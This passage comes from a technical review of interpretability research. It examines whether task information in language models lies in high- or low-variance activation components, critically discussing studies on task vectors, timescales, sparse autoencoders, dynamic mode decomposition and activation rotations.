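The experimenters also swapped in the averages for other character counts. One prompt ended 42 characters into a line with a limit of 50, and the model predicted a line break because the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The experimenters made the swap at the last two tokens and in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model broke the line. This shows control over one decision in one prompt. The ablation covers many texts, but it removes the count instead of setting it to a chosen value.

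Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the subspace with probing and patching alone, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent separately. The model represents the count along a curve, which keeps neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors for high counts extremely long. A linear probe could still predict the count with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, but an analyst who tested only the probe's direction would have missed part of the representation.

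### Hidden from the analyst, or unused by the model

Information missing from an analyst's plot may still guide the model's output. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *ICLR* with invented networks of words. They gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences in which each word was linked to the next in the network, and the model had to continue with a word linked to the last one. They averaged each word's activations over its recent appearances and applied PCA to the averages. When the words were unrelated, such as "apple" and "sand", the first two principal components showed the network's shape once the model had seen enough examples.

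Park and colleagues then used the days of the week. The model already represents these as a ring in calendar order, and the new network linked them in a shuffled ring. At layer 21, the first two components still showed the calendar order, while the third and fourth showed the new order. With enough examples, the model's predictions followed the new order, so a plot of only the first two components would have wrongly suggested that the model had not learned it.

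However, the third and fourth components were not small relative to the whole residual stream. Seven average vectors can differ from one another in at most six dimensions, so these components rank in the middle of six rather than among thousands of minor directions. The experiment shows that the usual two-dimensional plot can miss task information, but looking at two more components would have been enough to find it.

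To test whether such components affect predictions, Park and colleagues used the networks of unrelated words again. They changed the last word's coordinates along the leading principal components to match another word's average coordinates, then checked whether the model's top prediction was now a neighbour of that other word.

| Network | No change | Two components changed | Three components changed |
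|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 20% | 61% | 77% |
| Square grid | 17% | 57% | 68% |
| Hexagonal grid | 7% | 30% | 42% |

The leading components therefore affect the answer, and including the third increases the effect on every network. But Park and colleagues did not make the same change to the third and fourth components in the weekday task. The claim that the model uses those two components is based on how well their arrangement matches the model's predictions.

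In the experiments, linked words also moved closer together in activation space as the sequence grew. This reorganisation was nearly complete shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply, so a representation can contain the structure of a task before the model follows it reliably.

A relationship between features can be weak in the residual stream but strong after an attention head's weights transform them. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the length of the current line and the width of the lines separately. In the stream, the cosine similarity between a length direction and a width direction is never much above 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found a head whose weights align the two sets, so that the direction for a given length has a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with the direction for a slightly larger width. The head therefore responds strongly when the line is almost full.

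### When a model has the information and does not use it

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, gave models a piece of text followed by "label:", without examples or instructions. The models almost never produced the intended label, because nothing in the prompt identified the task. For example, given "Donald Trump, label:", "President" is as reasonable an answer as "Male".

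The experimenters then passed the last token's activation h through a trained filter:

h_new = h W_enc W_dec

Here h is a row vector. W_enc maps it to r numbers, and W_dec maps those back to a vector of the original length, discarding everything else in the activation. After the filter, the last token could no longer attend to earlier tokens, so the later layers had only the filtered activation to use. On film reviews, a filter with r = 2 greatly improved the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose stream has 2,048 dimensions. The activation therefore already contained the review's sentiment in a form that two numbers could capture, even though the model had not used it to answer.

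Cho and colleagues conclude that models have information about many possible tasks and perform the intended one once the rest is removed. Their filter gives this less support than it appears to, because it can also add information to the residual stream. After training the filter to produce "positive" and "negative", they retrained one half at a time to produce "A" and "B". Retraining W_dec gave 84% accuracy and retraining W_enc gave 0%, so the filter can introduce new answers as well as remove distractions. A projection that could only delete components would better test whether removal is enough.

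For prompts that contained examples, Cho and colleagues measured how much of the variance across prompts for one task lay in the first principal component. In the later layers of Llama 3.2 1B, this share rose to about 60% as the number of examples increased, though on film reviews it fell before it rose. They suggest that the first component initially held information irrelevant to the task, that the examples caused the model to suppress this information, and that task information then took its place. If so, task information can move from a minor component to the dominant one as the prompt gets longer, and no fixed set of small components would hold it at every prompt length.

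On this account, a direction's share of the variance also depends on the choice of inputs. All the prompts in each measurement came from the same task and had the same format, so the difference between positive and negative reviews could easily become the main source of variation. The direction separating them might account for only a tiny share of the variance across general text.

To test whether the process matters for accuracy, the experimenters zeroed the outputs of attention heads that increased the share of variance within the filter's subspace. In Llama 3 8B, average accuracy on six classification tasks fell from 77.6% to 72.1%, compared with 76.4% when they zeroed the same number of random heads. The effect was larger when none of the examples showed the correct label, so the model could not copy it. Accuracy fell from 21.7% to 7.5%, compared with 18.9% for random heads. These heads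 contribute to the tasks, but zeroing a head removes its entire output, including any part outside the filter's subspace.

On a task that asked for the capitals of countries, no filter improved on the unfiltered activation, even with many dimensions. A low-rank filter did help on a task that asked for people's professions. Cho and colleagues explain that many people share a profession, so the model can discard most of what distinguishes one person from another. Each country has its own capital, so the model has to keep enough information to identify the country. By this account, the number of directions a task needs depends partly on how many different answers it has.

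### Equal-sized changes in different directions

*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* compared directions within the top 30 principal components. Each prompt contained five examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, followed by a new question. The two authors, Lee and Vijayan, looked at the values of the question word, the separator and the answer word along each component, and fitted a linear formula:

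answer value = α × question value + β × separator value + γ

The three components that best fitted this formula had an average R² between 0.65 and 0.99, depending on the model and task. Shuffling the answers reduced this average to 0.01 or 0.02.

Lee and Vijayan then shifted the final separator in five intermediate layers along either the three best-fitting or the three worst-fitting components, using shifts of equal size. The table shows how often the model's answer changed.

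| Model | Person and sport: best fit / worst fit | Country and capital: best fit / worst fit | Product and company: best fit / worst fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 100% / 10% | 100% / 25% | 100% / 16% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 100% / 9% | 96% / 8% | 100% / 18% |
| GPT-J-6B | 98% / 12% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70% / 2% | 72% / 0% | 9% / 6% |

For the three older models, the direction of the push made a very large difference. Gemma-3-27B is a clear exception on the product task, where neither set of components had much effect. But the experiment only compares large components with each other. It does not test the thousands of directions outside the top 30, which are the ones relevant to this question.

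The good fit may also reflect position in the prompt rather than task knowledge. The five examples appear one after another, so a component that tracks position would give related values to the question, separator and answer of the same example. Shuffling the answers would destroy this relationship too, so the control cannot distinguish it from a link between the words' meanings. The push doubled the separator's values along the best-fitting components. If those values indicated position or prompt format, doubling them could disrupt almost any task. Applying the same push to a different task, or checking whether the model switched to a predictable new answer, would help separate these explanations.

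### Evidence that large components carry the answer

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Xu and colleagues, who gave Llama 3.1 70B definitions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the matching words, such as "moon". After 24 examples, the model correctly named 88% of the 1,854 kinds of object tested. The researchers first identified the components that held 95% of the variance at each layer, then searched for a subspace that the middle and late layers shared.

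They tested it with the patching method described earlier, restoring only this subspace at the last token of a corrupted prompt.

| What they corrupted | Most of the lost log-probability recovered | Approximate layer, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions in the examples | 91% | 40 |
| Answers in the examples | 88% | 40 |
| The definition in the question | 98% | 42 |

Random subspaces of the same dimension recovered much less. When the question was corrupted, the subspace still restored 82% of the lost log-probability at layer 78. Very little of the network remained after that layer to turn a partial clue into the answer, so the subspace must have carried most of the information that distinguished the correct word. Since the search favours high-variance directions, this result counts against the idea that task information lies mainly in the low-variance ones.

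The experimenters also removed everything outside the subspace at a single layer. Performance stayed close to normal except in the final layers. This test is less convincing than patching because later attention blocks can recover the missing information from earlier tokens, which the experimenters had left intact. There is little opportunity for this in the final layers, which is consistent with the drop in performance there. Patching after the question had been corrupted mostly avoids this problem because the earlier tokens then contain information about the wrong question.

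Removing the subspace itself did less harm than one might expect. At the most affected layers, the log-probability of the correct word fell by more than 1. If the logarithms are natural, a fall of 1 would cut a probability of 0.9 to 0.33. The damage was smaller when the prompt contained more examples. Xu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy or to other pathways that compensate. The answer may therefore be present in both large and small components, so showing that one group is sufficient would not show that the other lacks it.

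Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours linear, high-variance directions shared between layers, and may overlook task information with low variance. The inputs probably add to this bias. Every prompt asked the same kind of question in the same format about a different object, so the object's identity was likely a major source of variation at the last token. They found similar effects on four other tasks, including antonyms and capitals, but these tests also measured variance within each task. Measuring the subspace's share of the variance over general text could show whether it also accounts for much of the variance in ordinary use.

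*Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader finding, that high-level meanings, such as the scientific topic of a text, lie in low-dimensional subspaces where linear boundaries can separate them. This fits the experiments on individual tasks, but it does not show that the information lies in the high-variance components. A single direction is one-dimensional whether it has 0.01% of the variance or 90%, and a subspace with hundreds of dimensions can still hold little variance.

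### Deleting small components of the weights

An older line of evidence suggests that some small components do more harm than good. In *The Truth is in There* (2023), Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced LASER, a method that simplifies selected weight matrices in a trained model. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. LASER deletes the terms with the smallest singular values. Deleting them in some later feed-forward blocks improved accuracy on question-answering tasks without further training.

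However, a term with a small singular value can still produce a high-variance activation. The variance that a term adds to the output is σ² times the input variance along v. For example, a term with σ = 10 and an input standard deviation of 0.01 has an output standard deviation of 0.1, while a term with σ = 0.1 and an input standard deviation of 100 has an output standard deviation of 10. LASER would delete the second term first, although it contributes 10,000 times as much variance.

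An improvement after deletion also means that the deleted terms had been influencing the answers. They may have carried competing information, such as a plausible but wrong answer, rather than random noise. LASER searches for the matrix and amount of deletion that work best for a given task, so its gains do not imply that a model can lose small components everywhere without harm.

Salfati reports results that favour keeping all directions for general text. His companion study compared two ways of shrinking the stored attention data that a model uses to refer back to earlier tokens: reducing the number of directions, and keeping all of them at lower precision. With the same amount of storage, keeping all directions gave a perplexity between 4 and 364 points lower across five models. This is compatible with LASER, since a deletion that helps on one set of questions can hurt prediction on other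 text.

The relationship between a direction's size and its influence may also differ between model families. A 2026 study of how alignment training changes activations found that the largest directions were also the most influential in one family but not in another.

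## Do components that change across tokens or layers carry task information?

Some task information appears at only a few tokens. When a prompt conveys a task through examples, the activation that can transfer the task to another prompt appears mainly at the token just before each answer. The experiments that showed this moved whole activations, so they did not test whether a small component was responsible. The evidence is weaker for components that fade from layer to layer, because the main studies describe how these components change but do not measure their effect on the model's answers.

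### Task vectors before each answer

The prompts in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* contained examples such as "Q: true" followed on the next line by "A: false", which convey the task of finding antonyms. Each prompt ended with a new question and "A:", after which the model had to answer. The researchers call one layer's entire activation at this last colon a task vector. They copied it over the activation at the last colon of a second prompt, which had a different question and no examples. If the model then answered with an antonym, the vector had transferred the task.

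The question in the source prompt was a dummy, so the vector could not transfer the right answer. The researchers used 50 questions per task to choose the layer and measured accuracy on the others. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on three Qwen3 models.

In 12 of 14 simple tasks in Gemma 3, task vectors from prompts with more examples worked better, and their improvement roughly tracked the model's accuracy when it could see the examples. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. Even with 32 examples, vectors for these two tasks recovered less than half of the model's usual accuracy. The researchers suggest that counting may require the model to keep track of intermediate results, which one activation at one layer may not hold.

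Every example also contains a "Q", a colon after it, a line break and an "A". The researchers repeated the transfer with the activations at these tokens, overwriting the activation at the matching token in the new prompt. Transfer accuracy stayed near zero on most tasks. Yet once the prompt contained one full example, a linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from the activations at each of these tokens. Differences in vocabulary can't fully explain this, because the classifier's accuracy remained high among nine list tasks that used the same kinds of words.

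A transformer can work this way because attention gives each token access to earlier ones. The model can rebuild the task from the examples when it answers, so it doesn't have to keep the task in usable form at every token in between.

The difference between tokens is smaller than it appears in the main test, because a transfer can fail if the receiving token is the wrong place for the information. Moving activations from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer partly restored some tasks. In Qwen3, vectors from the colon before the answer also had some effect at several other tokens. Transferable task information is therefore concentrated before the answer, but some of it exists elsewhere.

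When an answer has several unrelated parts, the transferable form of the task information changes again within the answer. In one task, the model was given a word and a product, such as "opponent, iDisk", and had to answer with the word's antonym and the product's company, "ally, Apple". The vector from the colon restored only the first part of the answer. To restore a later part, the researchers copied the activation at the comma before it.

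| Model | Accuracy on the next part, vector from the colon | Accuracy on the next part, vector from the matching comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

The comma's activation restored almost nothing on the parts after the next one, where accuracy was at most 1.6%. Accuracy on the next part was also lower than when the researchers transferred a single task, possibly because the model needs information from both the colon and the comma.

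### Is the transferable part small?

A task vector is a whole activation, so it includes both the dominant components and the small ones. The transfer experiments therefore don't show which of them the model needs.

The same researchers compared the task signal with the principal components of the task vectors at layer 29 of Gemma 3 27B. They trained a classifier to identify the task from activations at the other formatting tokens. They then tested it on activations at the colon before the answer, first in full and then reduced to their top 20 principal components.

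| Tasks | Accuracy, full activation | Accuracy, top 20 components | Share of the classifier's directions within the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List operations, such as reversing a list | 75% | 35% | 10–25% |
| Other tasks | 100% | 99% | 40–60% |

For list operations, much of the information that identifies the task lies outside the 20 components with the most variance, though the 21st of several thousand components may still have high variance. The classifier shows only that this information is present. The researchers did not transfer the top 20 components or the remainder separately, which would have shown which of them changes the model's answers.

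A task vector can become more effective without getting longer. In Gemma 3, the vectors tended to get shorter as the number of examples grew, even though they transferred the task better. In some Qwen3 models, they got longer.

Size may still explain why function vectors did not transfer tasks at all in Gemma 3. These vectors are the summed outputs of selected attention heads, and the researchers added them to the residual stream instead of overwriting what was there. In Qwen3, they also worked mainly when they came from the colon before the answer. The researchers suspect that the intervention was too weak in Gemma 3 because the added vectors were small relative to its residual stream, which grows from layer to layer.

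### How long does a direction keep its value?

Task vectors show when an activation can convey a task, but not how quickly each part of it changes. The autocorrelation curve described earlier adds up all components, so the large ones dominate it. To measure a single direction v, one can take its value at each token, z = v·h, subtract the average over the document, and correlate the result with itself k tokens later:

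ρ(k) = E[z(t) · z(t + k)] / E[z(t)²]

The direction's timescale is the first k at which ρ(k) falls below a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.37, for example, a component whose autocorrelation halves at every token has a timescale of 2 tokens, and one whose autocorrelation falls by 10% per token has a timescale of 10. Dividing by the variance removes the effect of a component's size, so a very small component can have as long a timescale as a dominant one.

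In a 2026 pilot experiment, a researcher applied this measure to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. The 90th-percentile timescale was 1 token both among 512 random directions and among the top 256 principal components. The researcher then searched for directions whose current value best predicts their later values, relative to their variance. Among 256 of these, the 90th percentile was 17 tokens. Shuffling the tokens within each document reduced it to 1, so the persistence depends on word order and not just on which words a document contains.

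About 31 directions accounted for about 80% of the excess persistence, meaning the total timescale above that of a typical random direction. These directions span a slow subspace, since random mixtures of them had a median timescale of 25 tokens, compared with 1.5 for random mixtures of the top 31 principal components. Most directions at this layer therefore change almost completely from one token to the next.

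The slow directions lean towards the high-variance components. About 48% of their squared length lies outside the top 256 principal components, compared with about 89% for a random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional stream.

The pilot's percentages describe where the slow directions point, not how much energy or variance lies along them. The variance along a direction v also depends on each component's variance. If 52% of v's squared length falls on components with a variance of 10, and 48% on components with a variance of 0.1, then the variance along v is 5.2 + 0.048, and the top components contribute 99% of it.

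Removing the slow directions eliminated nearly all the persistence in similar directions found from separate documents. Removing the same number of top principal components had almost the same effect, even though each of those components changes quickly, because a slow signal can be spread over many fast components. For example, a slow direction might lie at the same angle to ten uncorrelated components of equal variance. The slow signal then makes up only a tenth of each component's variance, so no component's autocorrelation exceeds 0.1 after one token if everything else changes at random. Adding the ten components together recovers the slow signal, because it has the same sign in each and the rest cancels. An analyst who measured the timescale of each principal component separately would miss the slow signal.

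The pilot provides little evidence about tasks. The slow directions mostly corresponded to a document's style, subject area, formatting and traces of its source website. The researcher used one model, one layer and one collection of web text, and never tested whether changing the slow or fast directions alters the model's output.

The timescale measure also does not detect task signals that stay constant throughout a document, only those that change slowly within it. For example, a component that stays at 0.5 throughout a French text becomes zero once the document's average is subtracted, so it has no timescale.

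### Separating what context predicts from what is new

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found that in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation lay within the span of the activations at the previous 500 tokens. Some of this overlap is automatic, since even 500 random directions span 22% of Gemma-2-2B's dimensions. Ordinary sparse autoencoders encode each token's activation without using the earlier ones.

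The temporal sparse autoencoder that they propose splits each activation into two parts:

x(t) ≈ predictable part + novel part

The autoencoder's attention layer estimates the predictable part of each activation from the activations at earlier tokens. A sparse code then approximates the remainder using few features. Lubana and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. It explained 73–79% of the variance, about as much as the best ordinary sparse autoencoder. The predictable part and the remainder differed greatly in size.

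| Text | Length, predictable | Length, novel | Variance explained, predictable | Variance explained, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 76.2% | 23.5% | 11% | 64% |
| Web text | 80.5% | 19.5% | 17% | 66% |
| Code | 74.2% | 26.0% | 14% | 65% |

If the two parts are at right angles, as the method intends, squaring these lengths gives the novel part only about 5–11% of the reconstructed energy, yet it explains about four to six times as much variance as the predictable part. A large constant shared by all tokens would produce this pattern, because context predicts the constant perfectly and it adds length but no variance. The novel part is therefore transient across tokens and low in energy but not in variance, so ranking components by variance would probably put much of it near the top.

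To see what the autoencoder's two codes contain, Lubana and colleagues split the activations for simple stories into slow and fast changes with equal energy. They compared each code with each half using a similarity score where 1 means identical structure. The predictable code scored 0.75 for slow changes and 0.18 for fast ones, and the novel code scored 0.19 for slow changes and 0.75 for fast ones. Ordinary sparse autoencoders scored between 0.35 and 0.37 for slow changes and 0.54 for fast ones.

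In 50 artificial stories with clear events, the predictable code was more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. Ordinary sparse autoencoders tended to group tokens by word, for instance putting every "and" together. Lubana and colleagues also used sentences such as "The old man the boat", where readers first take "man" as a noun and then must reinterpret it as a verb. The predictable code linked the words in line with the correct reading, whereas the ordinary autoencoders' codes mainly linked neighbouring words.

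These results suggest that broad context changes slowly and the identity of the current word changes quickly. The slowest features in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* likewise tracked the subject of an exam question most clearly. But a task can also depend on fast information. In "Q: true", the request for an antonym comes from the earlier examples, while the word "true" is new, and the model needs both to answer "false". Lubana and colleagues did not remove or swap the slow or the fast part, so their results don't show which part the model relies on for a given answer.

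### One linear map for all layers

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) describes how components change from one step to the next. Engineers developed it for measurements of systems such as moving fluids. An early application to text by Akrout (2023), in *Representations Matter*, took the steps to be consecutive sentences and used embeddings from a separate model. To study a transformer's layers, one instead looks for the single matrix A that best predicts each layer's activation from the previous one:

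h(l + 1) ≈ A h(l)

The eigenvectors of A are called modes, and each has an eigenvalue λ. Over n layers, the part of the activation along a mode is multiplied by λⁿ. Over 36 layers, a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks to about 2% of its original size, while one with an eigenvalue of 1.05 grows almost sixfold. With complex eigenvalues, part of the activation rotates between two directions as it grows or shrinks. The activation can still grow transiently when every eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude, because the modes may not be at right angles.

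In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) used DMD to compare the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. DMD approximates the Koopman operator, a linear description of a nonlinear system. They fitted a separate matrix to 100 questions from each subject and ranked its modes by energy, which here reflects a mode's total contribution to the activations over all questions and layers. They then compared the subspaces spanned by each subject's top 50 modes.

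In Qwen2.5-3B, each subject's subspace was most similar to that of another subject in the same broad category, such as science or humanities, 72% of the time, compared with 24% expected by chance. When Kayal and Dashti fitted the matrices separately to two halves of each subject's questions, a subject's subspace from one half was closest to its own subspace from the other half 97% of the time. Across seven Qwen and Llama models, the category matched 63% to 74% of the time.

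They also varied the number of modes. As a second test, they checked whether at least one of a subject's three nearest neighbours was also among the three subjects with names closest in meaning to its own.

| Highest-energy modes kept | Nearest subject in the same category | Shared a neighbour by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 19% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 30 | 72% | 74% |
| 50 | 72% | 75% |
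| 100 | 72% | 74% |
| Chance | 24% | 16% |

Topic information is therefore spread over a few dozen dominant modes. The 50 weaker modes added nothing measurable, but they might repeat information already in the stronger ones. Checking this would require testing the weaker modes alone.

Kayal and Dashti's comparison excluded the smallest components because they reduced the 2,048-dimensional activations to the 100 directions with the most energy before computing any modes. Ranking modes by energy also puts brief modes at a disadvantage. A mode that starts at 1 and halves at every layer has a total squared size of about 1.33 over 36 layers, while one that stays at 1 has a total of 36. The brief mode would rank far lower even if it were just as large at the layer where the model used it.

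The matrices fit the middle layers closely, accounting for about 99% of the activations' energy (their squared size) at each step. They could still get a component with 0.1% of the energy completely wrong, because it could fall within the unexplained 1%. Much of the fit also comes from the similarity between consecutive layers. In five subjects, predicting no change gave an average relative error of 24.5%, compared with 19.0% for DMD.

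DMD uses one matrix for every layer, so it may misrepresent components that specific layers add and later remove. In Llama 2 7B, for example, an early layer introduces the massive activations and one of the last layers cancels them, and a single growth rate cannot describe both changes.

Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they didn't change any of the modes, so the results don't show that the model uses them. They also didn't compare the modes with simpler summaries, such as the average activation for each subject. Questions about chemistry and history contain different words, so an average might separate the subjects just as well. Without that comparison, the 72% is evidence of topic information in high-energy directions, but not of information in how those directions change with depth.

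### How quickly an added change fades

A more direct way to study fading is to add a small change and follow it through the layers. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) did this in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, using a very small transformer with six layers, a width of 64 and one attention head per layer. They trained it to fill in hidden symbols in artificial sequences, not to model language.

Each sequence came from a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. The chain's transition matrix has its own eigenvectors, and each describes a statistical pattern that fades over the sequence. If its eigenvalue is λ, the pattern's correlation length is

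ξ = −1 / ln|λ|

An eigenvalue of 0.862 gives a length of about 6.7 symbols. Haggi-Mani and Rish added a small amount of one eigenvector to the first symbol's input and measured, at each layer, the cosine distance between the altered activation and the original. They fitted an exponential curve to these distances to get a decay length, which is the number of layers over which the distance falls to about 37% of its value. For comparison, they trained a similar network without attention.

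| Correlation length in the sequence | Decay length without attention | Decay length in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 6.73 symbols | 2.18 layers | 6.84 layers |
| 4.70 | 2.16 | 3.95 |
| 2.52 | 2.32 | 6.21 |
| 0.83 | 2.10 | 4.21 |
| 0.50 | 1.78 | 6.58 |
| 0.26 | No reliable fit | 1.27 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Haggi-Mani and Rish's conclusion that the transformer selectively preserves slow patterns and suppresses fast ones. Decay lengths vary much more in the transformer than in the network without attention, but they don't follow the correlation lengths closely. A pattern that lasts half a symbol survives for almost as many layers as the slowest one. The correlation between eigenvalue size and decay length was 0.435 in the transformer and 0.553 in the network without attention. With at most 15 patterns, a correlation of 0.435 could easily be due to chance.

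Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge that the ordering is weak. They note that each change they injected probably excited several of the network's own modes at once and that six layers are too few for precise fits.

The contrast between types of data is clearer. When the training sequences had almost no lasting correlations, changes faded faster in the transformer than in the network without attention wherever both decays could be fitted. Typical decay lengths were 0.60 to 1.39 layers in the transformer and 1.79 to 3.45 layers in the network without attention. How long a component survives across layers may therefore depend on whether the training data made it useful to keep.

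Cosine distance can also fall when an added change has not faded. If the change keeps its size while the rest of the activation doubles in length, the distance falls to about a quarter of its original value. The result is therefore compatible with Vardhan and Teja's finding that the length of the displacement grew.

Haggi-Mani and Rish also tracked the activation only at the symbol they had altered. Attention could have copied the information to other positions before it faded there, so a component can be transient at the token where it starts and still influence an answer elsewhere.

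### A component that is both brief and small

These designs would treat a brief, small component in very different ways. Imagine a component that equals 5 at the colon before each answer, which is one token in 50, and zero everywhere else. Its average energy per token is 25/50, or 0.5. If the full activations have an average energy of 1,000 per token, the component accounts for 0.05% of it.

A task component that appears only at answers, 50 tokens apart, would have a timescale of 1 token, the same as most random directions, so this measure could not distinguish it from noise. The timescale covers only the autocorrelation up to its first drop, so it would miss the correlation that returns 50 tokens later, at the next answer. Detecting a task signal that fades and returns requires the whole autocorrelation curve.

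A temporal sparse autoencoder might classify the component as novel at the first answer and predictable at later ones, because its attention layer can predict the component from the same value at earlier colons. Predictable information can therefore be brief, so removing only the novel part could leave a transient task signal in place.

Kayal and Dashti reduced the activations to 100 directions, which could have removed the component. Injecting a change along the component, as Haggi-Mani and Rish did, would show how many layers the change lasts, but not whether the model normally produces the component or needs it for the answer.

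Only the task-vector experiments test the effect on the model's answer, and they do so at the relevant token, the colon. But they copy the whole activation, so the task would transfer whether a low-energy component or a larger one carried it. Copying only the low-energy component, while leaving the rest of the receiving activation unchanged, would distinguish these possibilities. The experiments in the next section rotate the directions that vary most between tokens, which tests whether the output depends on those directions, but they are not necessarily low-energy.

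## Is the low-variance remainder needed for generation?

Language models need the low-variance remainder as a whole. Nearly every output changed when Guda scrambled it in ten instruction-tuned models and, in another test, replaced it with the remainder from one token earlier. But this remainder is everything outside fewer than 30 directions, so it includes some large components, and none of the experiments changed only the small ones.

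### Splitting an activation into four parts

Guda's method writes the activation h at a given layer as a sum:

h = P + D + S + F

P is the component along the readout direction of the token the model currently predicts. To find the other parts, Guda takes the activation at the last token of each prompt in a set, removes P, and applies PCA to what is left. D is the component along the leading directions, S the component along the next ones, and F the rest.

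D can have at most 12 directions and S at most 16. On a set of story openings, both reached these limits in all ten models, so together they covered the top 28 principal components. F covered about 99% or more of each model's dimensions.

Guda describes D as nearest to the prediction and F as farthest from it, and explains in a summary on the forum LessWrong that "nearer" means earlier in the order of variance. The experiments therefore compare directions along which prompts differ more with directions along which they differ less. Removing P first probably changes that order very little, because the predicted token's direction lies at 84–87° to the main axes of variation. Chance would give similar angles, although Guda takes them as a sign that models keep most variation away from the readout. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is about 84° from a 45-dimensional subspace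 and 87° from an 11-dimensional one.

F could have most of the energy even if it has little of the variance, because a large value shared by all prompts adds energy but no variance. Guda subtracts the prompts' average to find the directions of D and S, but not when splitting an activation, so any part of the average outside P, D and S stays in F.

### Rotating one part at every token

In the main experiment, Guda gave the models 80 story openings and let them write up to 64 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. At every token, about 70% of the way through the layers, he applied a fixed random rotation within one part of the activation. The parts he tested were D, S and the top of F, meaning the leading principal components within F. The control was a rotation within 12 random directions.

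| Rotated part | Number of directions | First changed token, average | Changed at the very first token | Changed task framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 1.17 | 64.0% | 42.3% |
| S | 16 | 5.63 | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| Top of F | 33–51 | 6.52 | 23.1% | 6.5% |
| Random | 12 | 22.86 | – | 1.5% |

The count starts at 0 for the first generated token, and the averages exclude runs whose output never changed. The figure of 22.86 comes from the Guda summary, which also gives an example from Llama 8B. Given an opening about a spacecraft leaving hyperspace, the unaltered model continued the story. With D rotated, the output began with a statement that the model was happy to continue but wanted to make sure it understood the context. With S rotated, the output matched the original continuation for only the first 31 tokens.

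The framing percentages cover only the outputs that Guda classified, which for D were 577 of 800. D still has by far the largest effect as a share of all 800 outputs, at 30.5%, compared with 7.5% for S, 6.0% for the top of F and 1.4% for the random control.

Guda suggests that models separate directions that affect the next token from directions that affect later ones. A simpler explanation is that some rotations disturb the model more than others. A random rotation moves a component by a squared distance of about twice its energy, so rotating a larger component is a stronger intervention. The control matches D in the number of directions but not in energy. Twelve random directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream hold about 0.3% of its energy on average, while the top of F holds 23–31% of F's energy. If F has most of the stream's energy, rotating the top of F was on the order of 100 times stronger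 than the control. The gap between 6.52 and 22.86 is therefore not evidence that these directions matter more than others relative to their energy.

A weaker disturbance would also take longer to change the text. The output changes only when the rotation puts a different token in first place, and a weak rotation can do this only where two candidates are nearly tied. Suppose a rotation changes each token with the same probability p, whatever came before. The first change then comes, on average, at position

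(1 − p) / p

From the observed first-token shares of 64.0%, 28.2% and 23.1%, this formula gives 0.6 for D, 2.5 for S and 3.3 for the top of F. The measured averages are all about twice as high, as expected if some prompts are harder to disturb than others. So the later changes for S and the top of F don't require these parts to have a special role in later text.

The difference in framing may partly follow from the timing. The first five tokens often determine what kind of reply follows, so a reply that keeps them is less likely to change framing. If every change of framing happened in a run that changed at the first token, about 48% of such runs changed framing for D (30.5 out of 64.0), compared with 27% for S and 26% for the top of F. The gap between D and S would shrink from a factor of four to less than two. Weakening the rotation of D until it takes effect as late as that of S, then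 comparing the outputs, would show how much of the difference remains.

Part of D's immediate effect might come through the readout direction that the method is meant to set aside. Guda says that rotating D leaves P untouched because the two are always at right angles, but the method as described guarantees the right angle only when all prompts predict the same token. Each prompt has its own P, while all prompts share the directions of D. If one prompt predicts "I" and another predicts "The", D can include the difference between the readout directions for those two words.

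The results for S and the top of F are statistically indistinguishable, which Guda takes as a sign that his boundaries divide a continuum. With ten models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in timing runs from −1.4 to 3.2 tokens, so a real difference of two or three tokens is still possible. The usual order of D and S was also reversed in GPT-OSS 120B, where rotating S changed the first token in 36.2% of cases, compared with 28.8% for D.

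### Changing a part only once

Guda rotated the parts at every token because a single rotation had little lasting effect. When he rotated D once, about an eighth of the way through the layers, its direction changed by 100.5–103.5°. By the next-to-last layer, the difference had fallen to 0.2–1.7° in the seven models that use all their parameters for every token, and to 1.8–4.7° in the three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. On a more varied set of prompts, the difference in GPT-OSS 120B was still 30°. S recovered in much the same way.

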